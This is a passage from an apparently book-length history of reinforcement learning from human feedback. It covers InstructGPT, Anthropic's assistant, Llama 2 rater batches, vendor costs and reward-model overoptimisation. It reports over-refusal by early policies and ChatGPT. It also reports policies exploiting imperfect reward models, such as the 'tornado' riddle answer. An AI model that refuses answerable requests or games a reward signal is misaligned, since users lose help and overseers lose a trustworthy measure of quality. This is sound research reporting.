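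In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this method, which they called "rejection sampling", on Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. They compared n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and raters clearly preferred the responses from larger n. Very roughly, Anthropic's best models trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as best-of-64 or better, though the two sets of models came from different stages of the project.

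Best-of-n needs no value function, no clipping and no changes to the model. But every reply takes n times as much computation to generate for as long as the product is in use, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training. Best-of-n is also slower for users, who see nothing until the program has chosen a reply. Anthropic's raters complained that conversations with the best-of-n models took longer, and the company raised their pay to compensate. Best-of-n also depends on the reward model just as much as PPO does. A larger n makes it more likely to find a good answer, but also more likely to find a bad one that the reward model scores highly.

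### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that gap came from GPT-3 failing to recognise requests, so the team also gave it an introductory text with examples, which two researchers had each spent an hour trying to optimise. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

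InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate written demonstrations. This matchup is the most useful one for judging what human comparisons contributed. The comparisons and the reinforcement learning therefore added a good deal beyond the demonstrations, although OpenAI did not test how much spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped.

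Nostalgebraist had objected that the 2020 summary model was judged by the people who trained it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired raters who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured the model at about the same rate as the raters who had. This shows that the result did not reflect only one small group's taste. But the new raters came from the same two suppliers, so it does not show that the public would agree.

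The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of research datasets rewritten as instructions. Each of these models saw about a million examples, far more than InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, but InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers pointed out that research datasets were a poor match for what customers asked for. The datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and factual questions, which made up only about 18% of customer requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

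InstructGPT was also more reliable in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories.

All this took little computing power. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model. In 2022, then, neither the size of the base model nor computing power seemed to be the main limit on making a helpful assistant.

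There was a cost in other abilities. On several standard benchmarks, reinforcement learning made the model worse, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few solved examples (higher is better):

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Plain PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
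| DROP (passages that need arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next event) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To reduce the lost performance, the team mixed in updates during reinforcement learning that trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text, using eight such examples for every answer the policy wrote. This doubled the training time but recovered most of the lost performance, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. OpenAI called the version with this mixture InstructGPT. It still did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 without solved examples, scoring 59.9 compared with 64.3.

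On the smallest model, the team tried a stronger KL penalty to hold the policy close to a model that still had those abilities. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, the scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training. As a result, when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave advice. Anthropic tried to train for both helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time.

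Bai and colleagues skipped the written demonstrations. They gave the model a long prompt of sample conversations with a good assistant, then trained it to produce the same next-token probabilities without the prompt. They called this context distillation and considered it closer to prompting than to supervised fine-tuning. In their view, the only essential steps were collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning.

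Raters held open-ended conversations with the model. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

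Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on helpfulness. This makes sense, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually the most harmful one. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn to judge both qualities, and large models did this best. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one.

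Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy if they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A refusal like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores high on harmlessness. A better reply might explain why the request was harmful or try to talk the person out of it, which the team compared to hostage negotiation. But raters had always steered these conversations towards the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of a skilful response.

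The team reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future. More comparisons of the original kind would probably not have helped, because the remedy was to ask raters a different question. This required new data but no new theory.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) reports that models became much better at following instructions whether they were trained on helpfulness data alone or on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model trained on both was significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness data alone.

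### Fresh comparisons every week

Like the reward network in the Pong experiment, a chatbot's reward model is least reliable on the very good answers that reinforcement learning is supposed to produce, because it has seen few of them. Anthropic therefore trained the best policy it could, had raters compare that policy's answers, added the comparisons to the existing data, and then trained a new reward model and a new policy. It repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons. The purpose was the same as in OpenAI's 2019 project, but the weekly schedule made the raters and the training less dependent on each other.

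Raters clearly preferred the resulting models. These had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings, so the team ran a controlled test. The team trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and another on the same number, split equally among the initial model's answers, best-of-n answers and answers from the weekly policies. All other settings were identical, and raters clearly preferred the second policy.

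This is some of the best evidence from 2022 that comparisons of better answers were in short supply. With the method and the number of comparisons held fixed, they produced a better assistant, but they took time to collect because each round had to wait for the previous one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have become more skilled during the project, so some of the gain may have come from better judgement.

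Comparing good answers is also harder. As the assistant improved, each new comparison became more useful, but its outcome became harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly policies.

Anthropic relied far less on the KL penalty than OpenAI did. It set the penalty's weight at 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also found no alignment tax in their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models, which did better on most benchmarks after training when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about as well as before when it did. Only the small models got worse. Size alone cannot explain the difference between the companies' results, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model got worse when trained without the pretraining mixture, including on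 HellaSwag, which both companies used. The two projects differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to write ideal replies, and raters preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this because many of the writers' questions were easy.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training briefly in its launch post. OpenAI used the same methods as for InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. It started with a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year. For supervised fine-tuning, people wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue.

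To collect comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. It trained reward models on the rankings, used them to train the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times. The post gives no figures for the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, or for the size of the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of ChatGPT's quality came from a better base model and how much from more or better human data.

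OpenAI listed some of the method's weaknesses in the same post. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model could only predict what the trainers would like. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly.

The recipe spread anyway. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described the three stages as the usual pipeline and RLHF as the most successful kind of method for learning from preferences. They also called RLHF complex and often unstable, and proposed a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO.

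The recipe probably appealed to developers for several reasons. It worked for writing and conversation, where no program can mark the answers, and it needed little computing power compared with pretraining. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either, so developers did not have to pay raters to cover every task. Developers could also drop or replace parts of the recipe. Anthropic managed without demonstrations and nearly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n could replace PPO. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found a way to do without the comparisons. Both went back to their raters each time the model improved, so a company that adopted the recipe needed continuing access to raters as well as a dataset.

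## 2022 to 2026: recruiting, instructing and checking the raters

Companies collect comparisons in a cycle. They choose prompts, write instructions and screen raters. The raters read two or more answers to each prompt and record which is best, often noting how strongly they prefer it. The company checks their work, uses each batch of comparisons to retrain the reward model and the chatbot, and sends the raters answers from the new version. Each step takes time, and a mistake at any step makes the comparisons less useful.

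### Prompts and instructions

InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to prompts typed by OpenAI's customers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they had to work out what the customer wanted, skipped prompts where the task was very unclear, and could not see how the customer planned to use the answer. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant. But people who ask a leading question may reward the answer that flatters them. Lambert mentions that having someone else judge the answers, an idea inspired by the researcher John Schulman, might help. This hardly works for live conversations, which cannot continue until somebody has picked a reply.

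OpenAI gave its raters long instructions with examples. It told them, for instance, that an answer should not assume "football" means American football, and should reject the premise if a prompt asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truth and harmlessness first in the final tests. In those tests, raters could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, they were to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

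OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to guess what someone might do with the text. During the project, OpenAI replaced that question with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

Anthropic mostly let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller one with more checking.

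Some of the disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, then tried asking for a single overall preference. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. To give an overall preference, a rater must also decide how much each quality matters, and people differ on that.

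### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It kept the team small so researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time.

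Anthropic started with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and invited workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. Bai and colleagues read their conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and raised varied topics, expecting them to be better judges too. They ended up with about 30 regular workers, half of them from Upwork. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers per task, and they supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. It paid the Upwork workers by the hour and found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid this way.

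It is unclear how much the screening helped. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's second group, which came from the same suppliers but took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI designed the test mainly to find people who noticed sensitive content, so it may have worked without raising agreement. But the result gives no reason to think a stricter test would have made raters' choices more consistent.

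### Recording a choice

OpenAI's raters gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, answered the yes-or-no questions, and then ranked all the answers. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Anthropic showed raters two replies with an eight-point scale between them, which had no midpoint, so they had to favor one. Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

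Meta tried to use the strength of each preference. Its raters marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chatbot of that name, describes a change to the reward model's loss:

loss = ln(1 + exp(rejected − chosen + margin))

The margin was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest choice, so training pushed the scores further apart when the rater had a stronger preference. Adding the margin raised the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins up to three times as large gave 62.9%.

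Some companies also let raters improve an answer. During Anthropic's weekly rounds, Upwork workers could edit a reply, and the team recorded the edited version as better than the original. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same practice at Meta, where some of the data ranks three answers from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. Editing takes longer than choosing, but it can give the reward model an example of a better answer than either one the chatbot wrote.

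### What disagreement does to the signal

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. They suspected that this sample was harder than average.

A simple model helps to interpret such figures. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

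agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. If they agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75% of the time.

When raters make random mistakes, the reward model needs more comparisons to learn the same preference. For example, if only one answer in each pair admits to being unsure, and that answer is the better one in 60% of pairs, flawless raters would choose it 60% of the time, 10 points above chance. Raters who are right 75% of the time would choose it 55% of the time, only 5 points above chance. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a signal half as strong takes about four times as many. Raters who are right with probability p need to supply about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many comparisons as flawless ones.

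| Who is judging | Agreement | Implied accuracy (p) | Comparisons needed, relative to flawless raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, two screened raters | 72.6% | 84% | 2.2 times |
| InstructGPT, two unscreened raters | 77.3% | 87% | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic, a researcher and a rater | about 63% | 75% | 3.8 times |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 81% | 2.6 times |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 74% | 4.3 times |

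The last two columns are rough. The Anthropic row assumes that researchers and raters were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right only 63% of the time. Agreement overstates accuracy when raters share a bad habit, as OpenAI's raters did in 2019 when they favoured copied summaries. Some disagreements are matters of taste, where neither rater is wrong.

Still, training appears to average out much of the noise. Anthropic's largest reward model, which learned only from the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Most of what they had learned was therefore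 common to the whole team.

### Checking the work

Anthropic couldn't easily check its raters' work by slipping in test questions with known answers, as Scale AI had in 2019, or by giving several people the same question, because each rater was having a different conversation with a chatbot that changed every week.

Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations instead. But choosing between two replies became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so raters who took on difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Paying or dismissing raters by that score would have pushed them towards easy questions. Anthropic went back to reading samples of the conversations. It had told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. Raters often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

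To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person each. For most prompts, it therefore could not tell whether a choice reflected a general view or one person's taste.

Meta did more checking. Applicants took four tests. The first was 50 minutes of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In the third, applicants graded and ranked answers, and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least six prompts. Experienced content managers also reviewed the submitted work and approved it, fixed small faults, or sent it back with comments.

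### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta described its data collection in unusual detail. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figures for the human data behind Anthropic's later models. For Claude 2, Anthropic said only that it had added some non-English feedback.

Meta began by collecting answers written by people. It found that a few thousand good examples worked better than millions from outside datasets, and it stopped after collecting 27,540. The team then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so it decided to have raters spend more of their time comparing answers.

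For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two replies and chose one. To make the two replies less alike, Meta generated them with different versions of the chatbot and different amounts of randomness in the choice of tokens. It asked for a choice between two replies rather than a ranking of many so that it could cover more prompts for the same effort. It collected helpfulness and safety judgements separately. For safety, raters tried to provoke bad replies and noted whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the chosen reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any comparison in which a rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.

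Raters delivered the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which came to 1,418,091 in all. These are five of the batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per reply | Average tokens in the conversation, including one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |

The last batch was 45 times as large as the first, because Meta had hired more raters and the existing ones had become faster with practice. Building up this workforce took most of the project, and the first seven batches together contained only 20% of the comparisons. No matter how much it paid, a company could not have got a million comparisons within a month this way.

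The comparisons also became harder. Meta asked for simple prompts at first, then for more complex ones and longer conversations. Raters had about 700 tokens to consider for each choice in the first batch, counting both replies, and nearly 1,300 in the last. The chatbot also improved, so the two replies were closer in quality. The share of choices marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta's final reward model predicted 80.7% of the strongest helpfulness preferences correctly but only 54.7% of the weakest, where guessing would get 50%. Each comparison in the later batches therefore probably took more work and gave a weaker signal, although the reward model was still improving when the collection ended.

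### Why comparisons go stale

Meta could not collect all its comparisons at the start, before they became harder, because a reward model trained on an early version's answers is poor at judging a later version's, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already found. Early pairs might mostly compare a rambling reply with a coherent one, which trains the reward model to score coherence highly. A few weeks later, when every reply is coherent, the reward model has had little training in telling a correct reply from a subtly wrong one. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest chatbot before each round of training, and trained five successive versions with RLHF.

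Researchers call comparisons of the current model's answers "on-policy" data. Lambert notes that the term is looser here than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where it refers to data from the very latest policy. For comparisons, answers from a closely related model are usually good enough.

Old comparisons still have some value. Meta first trained its reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons, many of other models' answers or web forum posts. It kept using them after its own data arrived, because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. For Llama 3, Meta collected comparisons in six rounds. It trained the reward model on all its comparisons, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model. So age seems to matter more when comparisons are used to train the chatbot directly.

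The weekly cycle also let Meta test its progress cheaply while collecting training data. The company could show raters one reply from the new version of the model and one from the old, and see which they preferred.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Most companies buy comparisons from a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the hundreds of raters needed. Lambert, who has trained models at the Allen Institute for AI, says vendors had more bargaining power than their customers. They could organise only a limited number of people and favoured large orders and famous customers, so a new company might struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discounted the first batches to win a customer. Lambert also says that some failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbade the buyer from publishing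 the results.

In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks finding unclear instructions, and the buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

Before the first delivery, the buyer needs a working chatbot for the raters to talk to, a way to train on each batch within days, and tests that show whether the batch helped. Without these, the buyer can't tell the vendor what to change, and the comparisons become outdated while the team catches up. Postponing the work is difficult because vendors schedule raters weeks or months ahead, especially those who can judge mathematics or code. A team that falls behind may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model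 it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons have probably never been used to train a finished model.

Written answers are easier to buy than comparisons, since they don't depend on the current state of the chatbot and the team can use them whenever it is ready. Lambert adds that many new teams avoid collecting human comparisons by using a language model's judgements or somebody else's reward model. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human comparisons along with the methods used to collect them.

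### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants 100,000 comparisons, each takes five minutes, and raters earn $30 an hour. The work takes 8,333 hours and costs $250,000 in wages. Forty people working 30 hours a week would need about seven weeks. Each comparison costs $2.50, roughly 350 times the 2017 estimate for a choice between two short video clips.

If each comparison took two minutes, the wages would fall to $100,000. If each took 15 minutes and required a specialist who earns $100 an hour, they would rise to $2.5 million.

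A vendor's price also covers recruiting, software, checking and profit. If half the price went to the raters, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy the same 100,000 comparisons, at $5 each. If the buyer then discarded the first two of six equal batches, each comparison it kept would cost $7.50.

Asking three people to judge every pair triples the wages to $750,000 and keeps the same 40 people busy for 21 weeks. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time (all three are right in 42% of cases, and exactly two in another 42%). The company could instead spend the same money on 300,000 different pairs, each judged once. By the formula for noisy raters, those 300,000 single judgements are as useful as about 75,000 flawless ones, while the 100,000 majority votes are as useful as about 47,000. OpenAI's decision to use one rater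 per comparison was therefore probably sensible for training a reward model. Repeated judgements are more useful for building test questions and spotting careless raters, but they do little to correct mistakes that most raters share.

Llama 2's comparisons would have taken 118,000 hours and cost $3.5 million in wages if each took five minutes. Meta could afford that, but finding enough raters would have been harder, since the final week's batch alone would have required almost 700 raters working 30 hours each.

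### Pay and upsetting material

Anthropic tried to pay all its raters well above California's minimum wage, and it often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, because they weren't paid for lost time. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters an anonymous survey, and 19 replied, fewer than half the team. Of these, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, 18 found the work enjoyable and six found it repetitive. But people who disliked the job may have been less likely to stay in it or to answer the survey.

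Both companies wanted careful work from a small group, but conditions on the wider market could be much worse. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. These figures depend partly on how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that the client rejects. The study covered all kinds of tasks, years before companies hired raters for chatbots, so it does not show what those raters earned.

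Labelling toxic text is a different job from comparing answers. Workers read abusive or violent text and grade how bad it is, usually to train or test a filter. OpenAI's raters did some of this work to test InstructGPT, scoring the toxicity of models' replies to 1,729 prompts, many of them offensive. The survey did not ask about that work separately, so it doesn't show how raters felt about it.

Safety comparisons resemble both jobs. The rater chooses between two replies, but first has to provoke the chatbot into writing something harmful, and may then have to read two harmful replies closely enough to compare them. Anthropic warned its raters that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. It gave much of the safety work to a second group of Mechanical Turk workers, whom it employed less regularly than the 30 or so people it talked to every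 day.

### The contractors of 2026

Language models could do much of the judging by 2026, but companies still paid large numbers of people to do it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and criticising the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also used human reviewers.

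Real conversations are a better guide to what users want than prompts that raters make up, but they contain private information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reviewers could not see usernames but could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes suggested where the person lived. OpenAI first ran a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledged that it could miss some. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Meta had avoided this problem with Llama 2 by using no data from its own users.

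Eight days later, Cox published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), based on further leaked documents and interviews with contractors. According to one document, OpenAI's projects could include more than ten thousand contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. If ten thousand people each worked ten hours a week at the $30 an hour assumed above, their wages would total $3 million a week. The document did not give the contractors' actual hours or pay.

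Some contractors had a chatbot do the work for them. Two told Cox that people had lost their jobs for this, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted doing it, saying "I just needed a little boost", and said they felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

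Catching contractors who use chatbots takes more people. OpenAI's projects employed reviewers to check other contractors' work, but they were not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the document called unreliable. They had to look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work, and they could not tell the contractor what had raised suspicion. Measuring agreement would probably not help, because contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other. The company would be paying them for the chatbot's judgments, which would look unusually consistent.

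A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. If one rater in a hundred always picks the answer they think is worse, and everyone is otherwise right 75% of the time, overall accuracy falls only to 74.5%. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, it falls to 72.5%, and the company needs about 23% more comparisons to make up for it. One such rater matters more on a small team. At Anthropic in 2022, about 20 people produced most of the early data, so one of them could have supplied 4% of it.

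## 2022 to 2026: what more data, larger models and longer training bought

A developer with a working RLHF system can spend more on it by paying people for more comparisons, using a larger reward model or policy, or optimising further, either by running PPO for longer or by raising n in best-of-n. The last two options need more computing power. If human judgements were the main limit, extra comparisons should have improved assistants more than the other two did.

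### When a higher score stops helping

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their model's summaries got worse when they trained it too hard against a fixed reward model. In this problem, called overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Measuring this with human raters is expensive, because the changes are small and researchers need many ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters.

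"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model. The small model's scores for the policy's answers kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

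One of the test prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n picked with a 12-million-parameter reward model:

| n | Answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 tries, the small model picked the right answer. With 100, it gave a far higher score to some nonsense about a tornado. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

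Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of KL(policy, reference). With the gold reward set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the averages:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for the two methods. Roughly, α measures how quickly the reward rises, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The PPO formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

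The reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). For PPO the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd.

In best-of-n, the KL depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84, so d is about 1.35. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, values invented for illustration, best-of-16 gives a gold reward of 0.99. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Sixteen answers therefore give 79% of the maximum gold reward possible with this reward model. At 60,000 answers the gold reward falls to 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion answers to bring it back to zero. Best-of-n is hard to overdo because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

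Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-n can. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, again invented values, the reward peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4, a KL of about 55, and the gain falls back to zero at a KL of about 400. In the experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the team plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

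As reward models got larger, β fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion but gained less from optimisation, and its score peaked at almost the same KL. The team tried only those two policy sizes. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it kept the policy from moving too far but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

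### Why the true reward falls

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the small model's score equals the gold score plus a random error, and both are normally distributed. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky errors. The share of any gain that is real is

variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the error)

If the error's variance is a third of the gold score's, three quarters of each gain in the reward model's score is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

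Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the score being maximised rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain took four times the KL. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, while the KL grows with the square of the change because it starts from its minimum of zero. They suggested that training in this range might mostly be selecting among things the model could already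 do.

A linear trend in the reward model's score is weak evidence of whether people like the answers. To check the score's reliability, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Both models had learned from the same group of raters and could share mistakes, so the scores may have become unreliable before the models disagreed.

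Meta ran a similar check on *Llama 2*, using a second reward model trained on public comparisons, and saw no such divergence. It suspected that repeatedly updating its models had helped.

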